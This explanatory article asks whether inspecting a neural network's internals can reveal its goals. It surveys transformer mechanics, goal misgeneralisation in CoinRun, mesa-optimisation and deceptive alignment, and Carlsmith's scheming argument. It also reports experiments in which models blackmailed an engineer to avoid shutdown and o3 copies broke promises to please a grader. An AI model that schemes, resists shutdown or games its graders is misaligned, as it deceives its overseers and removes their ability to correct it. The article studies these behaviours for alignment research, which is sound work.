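# Can looking inside a neural network settle what goals it will pursue?

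## What is being asked: internals, training objectives and goals

The AI systems that now write software and hold conversations are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by a programmer. Engineers choose the procedure that adjusts these numbers but not the numbers themselves, so nobody can learn a system's goals by reading its source code. Some people instead try to infer what goals it will pursue from what its training rewarded. Others want to examine the network itself, since its developers can copy it, run it as often as they like and inspect every calculation it performs.

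Researchers disagree about whether looking inside a neural network can settle what goals it will pursue, partly because "looking inside", "goal" and "settle" each have several meanings. An argument that works for one meaning often fails for another. Distinguishing the meanings requires some knowledge of how developers train these networks and what the networks compute.

### How training sets the weights

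A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, its *weight*, and the weights together fix how the network turns an input into an output. Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The network takes an example and produces an output, and a formula grades that output with a single number, the *loss*, which is high when the output is bad. For every weight, the training program then works out whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

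$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w$ is any one weight and $\eta$ is the size of the step. This rule, called gradient descent, contains no term for how the network arrives at its answer, so any change that lowers the loss will do. Developers repeat the step an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

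The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down. In pre-training, the first stage, a language model's objective is next-token prediction error, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69 and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Pre-training produces a *base model*, which can continue text of almost any kind.

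In post-training, developers then rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The network produces text or actions, a grader assigns a *reward*, and the update makes the outputs that earned more reward more probable. The reward can reflect human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or a check on correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Next-token prediction measures error on each token separately against an existing text, while a reward can depend on the end result of a long series of actions, regardless of the steps, and this difference bears on goals.

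### Inside a transformer

Most leading models share a design, the *transformer*, introduced in a paper on machine translation, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original model used lists of 512 numbers, and large models can use tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. At the top of the stack, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

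Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each position in the text separately. In the original design it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Only the attention part moves information from one position to another, and it does so through several *attention heads* that run side by side, eight per layer in the original model. From the residual-stream vector $x$ at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*:

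$$q = W_q x, \qquad k = W_k x, \qquad v = W_v x$$

The three matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ consist of weights, and training sets them as it sets all the others. For position $i$ in the text, the head compares the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products (the dot product) and scales the result:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

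where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The scaling is there for the sake of training. If the entries are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors give larger scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the next operation into a region where the gradients almost vanish. That operation is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head uses those numbers to take a weighted sum of the values:

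$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, v_j$$

A last matrix, $W_o$, maps $r_i$ back to full length, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) merges the four matrices into two, one for queries and keys and one for values and output. This makes it easier to see that the query-key matrix determines where the head takes information from, while the value-output matrix determines what information it moves.

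For example, suppose a text has two tokens and the head is working at the second. Queries and keys have four entries each, and the query's dot product is 4 with the first token's key and 0 with the second's. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the attention weights are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$. If the first token's value vector is (10, 0) and the second's is (0, 10), the head passes on (8.8, 1.2), which is mostly a copy of the first token's value vector. A large model does this in every head of every layer for each token it produces. No single step is hard to follow, but the matrices are hard to interpret because their entries came from training and have no labels.

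### Architecture, weights and activations

People use "inspecting the mechanism" to mean three activities that support very different conclusions. The attention step is useful for distinguishing them.

The formulas above are part of the *architecture*. Every standard transformer uses them or close variants, and they are fixed before training begins. A network with random weights, which produces gibberish, has the same architecture as the trained network, so knowing the architecture alone cannot tell us what the trained network will steer towards. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this kind of knowledge in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online companion to their book on AI risk, where they ask whether someone in AI policy needs to understand queries, keys and values.) Architecture does limit what a network can do. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with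 no layers cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is guess the next token from the present one, however long it is trained. But such limits apply to every network of a given design, so they cannot be used to distinguish between those networks.

Analysing the trained *weights* means studying the numbers in $W_q$, $W_k$ and the rest. Training sets these numbers, which differ from model to model and stay fixed while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learning weights that implement algorithms, which transform an input step by step into an output. This work is so appealing because someone who could read those algorithms off the weights would know something about how the network responds to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Parts of this are feasible for very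 small models, but a large model has billions of weights.

Reading *activations* means recording the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. These include the queries, keys and values, the residual stream, and the 0.88 and 0.12 from the worked case, which are activations despite being called "attention weights". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for translating activations into text, compares them to neural activity in a brain and adds that they are about as hard to understand. Researchers can also overwrite an activation mid-run and observe how the output changes, which is called *steering* when the aim is to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Both methods provide evidence only about the inputs that were run, so any claim about other inputs is an extrapolation.

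The study of network internals is usually called "mechanistic interpretability", but researchers use "mechanistic" in different ways. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses. The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network. A looser one covers any description of a model's internals, including both weights and activations. The other two refer to a community of researchers more than to a method. A reported "mechanistic" finding about a model's goals may therefore rest on a demonstrated cause or only on a correlation.

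Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is an output, so researchers who read it are still observing the model from outside. It is easy to confuse with activations because it can look like a view of the model's thinking.

### What counts as a goal

Designers might train a network to steer a cleaning robot by rewarding it each time the robot reaches its charging dock. Someone who then says the network's goal is to reach the dock could mean any of three things.

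The statement may mean that the designers rewarded reaching the dock during training. In that sense the goal is the training objective, and the statement would be true even if the network had learned nothing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In the paper's example, a human designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that keeps water in. The cap therefore has a purpose, but it runs no search and pursues nothing. The paper also stresses that once training ends, a network's output no longer depends on the training objective. The robot's network computes its next move from its weights and sensor readings, without using the reward.

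The statement may instead summarise behaviour. An observer watches the robot for a week, and "it heads for the dock" is the shortest description that fits. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, and they note that one is always easy to find. Any object, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximises some objective, if only that of behaving exactly as it does. Such a summary is useful only if it is much shorter than the list of observations behind it and continues to fit new ones.

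The statement may instead be about causes, meaning that the goal is an internal representation that produces the robot's actions. In that case, a pattern in the network's activations stands for the dock, the steering depends on that pattern, and a researcher who altered it would send the robot somewhere else. The most demanding version of this claim is that the network is what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches through options and ranks them by an internal objective, though they leave open whether coherent goals require such a search. Inspection bears most directly on goals in this sense, but it also runs the greatest risk of finding nothing, since a network might reach the dock through a collection of habits (turn left at the sofa, follow the wall) without representing the dock anywhere.

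The worry about AI goals concerns the *learned goal*, an outcome that the trained system itself steers towards. Behaviour can be evidence for a learned goal, and an internal representation could explain one. The training objective is part of how the learned goal came about, but the two may differ. A learned goal also differs from an assigned task. AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, usually receive their tasks from users in ordinary language, so an instruction to book a flight is part of the input. The learned goal comes from the network itself, and includes whatever makes it follow that instruction faithfully, or only when somebody is checking.

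### What it would take to settle the question

Suppose that investigators find the pattern for the dock and show that shifting it shifts the robot's path. They have then identified the network's present goal, at least in the rooms where they tested it. That would be a real achievement, but it would not answer a buyer's most practical questions, such as what the robot does in a house with two docks or when the dock is behind a closed door. Answering them requires *predicting conduct in new situations*, and knowing the goal is not enough for that. Investigators also need to know what the network does when its representation of the dock is wrong, and whether some other mechanism takes over when the way is blocked. Prediction doesn't always require a goal either, since people can predict what a bottle cap will do without attributing one to it.

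Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical end, such as better control. A team could meet the second condition without the first if it learned to suppress an unwanted behaviour in a network but still couldn't predict what the network would do next week.

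*Guaranteeing* conduct is harder still. Testing cannot do it, because a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and some users will look for inputs that cause trouble. A guarantee would need an argument from the weights that covers every possible input. Developers also often keep fine-tuning a model after release and surround it with "scaffolding", software that supplies memory, web access and other tools, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. An argument about the original model would not automatically apply to the updated model or to the larger system.

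### The case for looking inside, and the case for reasoning from training

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying borrowed from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for growth, much as a gardener supplies water and a trellis, but cannot predict the exact structure that results, so knowing those conditions is a poor guide to what has grown. Outward behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive, and Amodei compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He calls the arguments that training might favour deceit or power-seeking vague and theoretical, and sympathises both with people who find them compelling and with people who find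 them laughable. He proposes a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of exposing tendencies to lie or seek power. In a footnote, he adds that the scan should work like a hidden exam and that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on its results, because the scan provides no independent evidence about a model that has learned to pass it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei did not promise that it would catch all of them.

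Researchers have since become less hopeful about explaining networks completely, including some who had worked on it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Both teams still study the internals of networks. Lindsey argues that the need to do so has grown because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may catch less.

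The case for reasoning from training starts from the fact that nobody can inspect systems that do not exist yet. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI far more capable than any human would very likely show goal-oriented behaviour and would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Their claim concerns what would follow from building such systems with anything like today's methods and understanding, so it does not depend on scanning any particular model. Those methods can already be studied. If training rewards success at long and difficult tasks, whatever mechanism emerges must be one that succeeds at them, and a person can ask what such mechanisms would have in common without reading any weights. Someone who reasons this way can accept that a scan might one day diagnose an individual model and still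 doubt that it would reveal much about that model's successors. The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from what training rewards to what the network ends up pursuing, because a training objective grades outputs, and two networks with different learned goals can give the same outputs on every training example.

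## What a training objective leaves open

Two networks can match on every training example and still have different learned goals, because of how the loss is calculated. For a network with weights $w$ and $N$ training examples, it is an average:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output on the input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between them. The average contains no term for any other input, so the two networks have exactly the same average penalty even if their outputs would differ on the next input. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because an agent receives reward only for what it does in situations it encounters during training.

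When several networks score equally well on the training objective, the one that training produces depends on factors such as the architecture, the starting weights and the kinds of solution that gradient descent finds most easily. Researchers call the resulting tendencies to favor some solutions over others *inductive biases*. These biases can make the outcome of training quite regular, but nobody can infer them from the objective.

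### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration, from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else scores. The researchers trained agents that saw only the pixels on the screen, and used 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising a route would not have helped. But in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

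The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from *goal misspecification*, where the reward is a poor proxy for what the designers want. As an example of misspecification, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The CoinRun reward was not misspecified, since the designers wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it for nothing else.

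An agent that misses the coin might simply be incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell a wrong goal from no goal. They compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and measures how probable the path would be if the agent were pursuing one of them. The right-hand sum does the same for "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for responding to what is in view. The prior probability of each reward function or device is $\eta$. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered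 at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behaviour.

The agents might also have been heading for the wall where the coin had always been, rather than simply going right. To test this, the team made the wall permeable, and the agents that reached it passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The team also examined the *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and uses those estimates to guide the training of the *actor*, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. One training run had produced two components with different stand-ins for the coin. A researcher who found the critic's estimates and took them for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would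 stop at the wall.

More varied training largely removed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. It is a little surprising that as few as 2% of levels could make such a difference, because an agent that ignored the coin in those levels but succeeded in all the others would still average at least 9.8 points out of 10, and so would have little to gain from learning the right goal.

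Such a small gain may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which approximately maximises average reward can still produce the wrong goal if the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. It proposes minimising the worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable score, and proves that an approximate solution is robust to goal misgeneralisation. An agent that ignores a moved coin has a large regret on that level, however rare such levels are, so training that searches for the worst case keeps selecting them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which an agent continued learning on levels where the coin had moved and came to pursue it without receiving any reward information there.

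These remedies all depend on levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end. Such levels are easy to build, but a developer who hasn't realised that an agent might confuse the two goals may never build one. Sometimes the right answer is itself unclear. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm.

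### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues had described the problem in 2019 with a similar example. An agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are equivalent. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might competently go to either.

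Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Gradient descent is the *base optimiser*, because it searches through possible weights, and the training objective is the *base objective*. A trained network that runs a search of its own is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the standard by which it ranks its options is its *mesa-objective* ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that produced good results. A *pseudo-aligned* network has a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in all the situations it may meet later. *Inner alignment* is the task of making the two objectives agree in those situations too, and *outer alignment* is the task of choosing a base objective that captures what the designers want.

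A network's internals are relevant because whether it is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, which its behaviour does not reveal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar surroundings, since it computes its actions from that objective. They also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which the network models the base objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other end, so no training score could expose it.

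The CoinRun experiments do not show that any of this happens. Langosco and colleagues write that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. Their agents may have compared possible futures and preferred those in which they ended up further to the right, or they may have had a strong habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Either would have produced the same failure when the researchers moved the coin.

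### Whether reward becomes the goal

People often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this misdescribes what reward does. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind Turner discusses, the change to the weights after the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta w = \eta \, R \, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

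where $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to that action. The gradient is the direction that would make the action more probable, and the reward $R$ sets how far the weights move in that direction. The network can become very good at earning reward without representing it. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect it to, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning the earlier rewards. A robot that cared about tidiness would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something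 else.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things equally. This refutes the claim that training on reward must produce an agent that wants reward. It does not show that such an agent is unlikely, because inductive biases could favour seeking reward over the alternatives.

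Turner limited the argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, in which the algorithm itself does no planning. Critics have pointed out that such an algorithm could still produce a network that plans, and might plan for reward. Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner did not analyse that case in the essay. Turner has since given up one argument, that thoughts about reward would arise too late in training to become a main motive. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect it to result from ordinary training.

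*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares a large language model that does what its developers intend with one that does what it believes its grader will reward. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team needed a situation where they would behave differently, much as Langosco and colleagues had created by moving the coin. They took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's implied the reverse. The team chose this over the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved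 the statement or recognised a test.

The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. When the copies were made from a version late in training, the one that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other broke it 9% of the time. For copies of an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied.

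This result counts against the idea that the later model had learned to do what its developers intended. It is weaker evidence against Turner, who defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, because the o3 copies never faced that choice. Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its actions, and note that a model might please graders as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

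Their finding also suggests that the fix for CoinRun may not work elsewhere. Adding a few training levels with the coin moved penalises an agent that simply heads to the right. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores well in every training environment, so making the environments more varied would not penalise it.

### Two readings of next-token prediction

Reinforcement learning can at least be described naturally in terms of goals. Pre-training optimizes a network only to assign probabilities to the next token, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that.

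Alignment researchers developed the *simulator* view of language models in response to GPT-3. Next-token loss grades each prediction only on its accuracy, not on what the prediction leads to. In pre-training, the network does not act on its own outputs or see their consequences, so it gains nothing by steering towards text that would be easier to predict. The text it learns from also comes from many people with incompatible aims. The view therefore likens the trained network to the laws of physics, which govern people who have goals but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a language model can produce a character with almost any goal and drop that character when the scene changes. On this view, goals belong to the characters, which depend on the prompt, and not to the network.

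*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Writing such a list takes only multiplication, but predicting it requires factoring the product. A predictor must also assign probabilities to results in scientific papers that the researchers themselves could not have foreseen. Training on prediction therefore continues to reward greater ability beyond the human level. Yudkowsky also compares a good predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. Because the task is different from being human and harder, Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if these networks solved it by thinking as humans do.

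One reply to Yudkowsky's post objected that the post shows the training task is prediction, but its title makes a claim about what the trained system is. The reply cited Turner's essay, and the comparison is fair because a network trained to predict need not want to predict, just as an agent trained on reward need not want reward. Other readers defended the narrower claim that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. That claim is about capability and doesn't establish what the network's goals are.

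The simulator view relies on a similar unsupported step, from "training does not reward steering" to "the network does not steer", since training can also produce things it does not specifically reward. Its premise also fits current models less well than it fit GPT-3, because post-training samples a model's outputs and rewards the model for where they lead, which pre-training, on this view, does not do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to inferring a system's nature from its training objective. It argues that humans are predictors of the next piece of sense data in the same sense that AIs are next-token predictors, and few people would take that as a full account of what humans want.

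### The same behaviour, taught in different ways

The simulator view helped Anthropic explain a specific failure. In 2025, its researchers had reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They suggest that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

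They then tried several ways of training the misbehaviour away. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime).

| Added training material | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
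| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the desired conduct in a situation very like the test, but those examples helped much less than ones that also explained the conduct. The advice transcripts look least like the test, since the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, but they matched the best result with a small fraction of the data. Their quality mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

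A low score on the three tests did not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice improved on both the tests and an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on a misalignment test and still differ in the disposition it is meant to measure.

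Training a base model on texts about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a related method. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to much the same scores. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such details may matter. They also cannot fully explain why their own methods work.

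Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly than intended. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad example, such as harmful advice, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey. A network can learn the narrow lesson alone. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the project, describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. The researchers obtained them by penalising changes in behaviour outside medicine. Without the penalty, training tends towards the general solution, which they found to be more stable and more efficient.

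This regularity limits how much the objective leaves open in practice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training run that would learn a narrow harmful task equally well but leave the model better behaved elsewhere. They found none among the 29 learning schedules they tried on one model and one dataset. They also recorded the model's activations on the test questions before the harmful fine-tuning, and these could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The network therefore already contained information about how the training would generalize that was not in the loss function.

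## Predicting goals from what training rewards

Many learned goals fit the same training objective, but some may be far more likely than others. Someone who wants to forecast a system's goals without examining its internals can look for precedents, count the goals that would score well, ask which are simplest, or work out which training would reinforce most.

### The precedent of evolution

The best-known precedent is natural selection, which favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists call the quantity it selects for inclusive genetic fitness. Yet few people want to maximise the number of copies of their genes, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky has long argued from this case that a process can select strongly for one quantity and still produce minds that want other things.

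In a chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked why an AI punished for stealing would learn only to avoid getting caught, when most children come to feel that stealing is wrong. Yudkowsky began his answer with evolution. Our ancestors did not know what led to genetic fitness. A mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food is much more likely to arise than one that makes it want descendants and also know that eating rotten food leads to fewer of them. Our ancestors therefore evolved many separate feelings, each tied to something that usually accompanied fitness at the time.

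Yudkowsky thinks that children's moral feelings also depend on parts that evolution supplied. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but only because they have the machinery for it, and a species without that machinery won't grow the same coat in the cold. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, then by this rough calculation about 7.5 megabytes specify a brain with 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to reuse what was already there. A brain that predicts other people by imagining itself in their place needs only a small addition to feel some of what they feel, and the addition helps an animal that trades favours. Gradient descent has no such limit on size and no such history, so Yudkowsky expects that no loss function would make it produce human morality.

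The first half of this case, that an AI's goals will differ from its training objective, depends on gradient descent resembling evolution in the relevant way. The second half, that an AI will not acquire human-like morals, is based on how little the two processes have in common. Both conclusions could be true, but every difference that supports the second makes evolution a weaker guide to the first.

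Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. He compares training instead to what a person learns within a lifetime, with evolution setting only the reward circuits and learning rules that this learning starts from. On this view, people came to like ice cream without anything going wrong. They ate it, it activated their reward circuits, and they became more inclined to seek it out. The lesson for developers is then to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope does not claim this is easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

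Critics of Pope replied that this amounts to advising developers to use the right reward. They also pointed out that, with the foods available to our ancestors, a taste for good nutrition would have led to the same choices as a taste that ice cream would satisfy even better. A designer who can communicate only through training examples has to know in advance which wrong lessons to rule out. Pope and the critics both expect a learner to pick up whatever the reward reinforced, but they disagree about how hard it is to foresee what that will be. Evolution can't settle this disagreement, because a single case doesn't show how often trained systems end up with unintended goals. It does show that they can, but CoinRun shows the same thing in an actual neural network.

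### Counting goals and comparing their simplicity

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the most careful statement of another argument. Carlsmith defines a *schemer* as a model that performs well in training because it wants power later, to pursue a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Almost any long-term goal could give a model this reason to perform well, whether it concerns paperclips, scientific knowledge or the welfare of shrimp. A model that is not scheming needs a much more specific goal to score as well, such as doing the task as intended or getting the reward itself. There are therefore many more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

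The argument starts from the premise that a long-term goal leads to good training scores. This holds only if the model understands that it is in training, plans far ahead and expects good scores to help it achieve that goal, for example by protecting the goal from modification. Even then, the comparison of numbers depends on how one counts goals. "Make paperclips until 2100" and "make paperclips until 2101" could be two goals or one, and with fine enough distinctions there are infinitely many goals in each group. Concluding that the larger group is more probable also requires assuming that training picks among goals roughly at random.

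Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized that step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by applying the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Suppose a network must answer 100 yes-or-no questions and is trained on the answers to 20 of them. There are $2^{80}$ sets of answers, about a septillion, that match those 20, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked among them at random, the network would do no better on new questions than by guessing. Real networks often do much better, so the number of possible solutions of a given kind is a poor guide to which kind training finds. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with any goal, such as making paperclips, equally easily.

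Their example refutes a way of counting that treats every possible pattern of answers as equally likely. Defenders of the argument can instead count settings of the network's weights. Many settings may implement one pattern of answers while very few implement another, which could explain both why networks generalise well and why counting patterns fails. But defenders would then have to show that schemers take up more of the space of possible weights than other models do, and listing many possible long-term goals does not show this. Carlsmith relied on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough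 to scheme.

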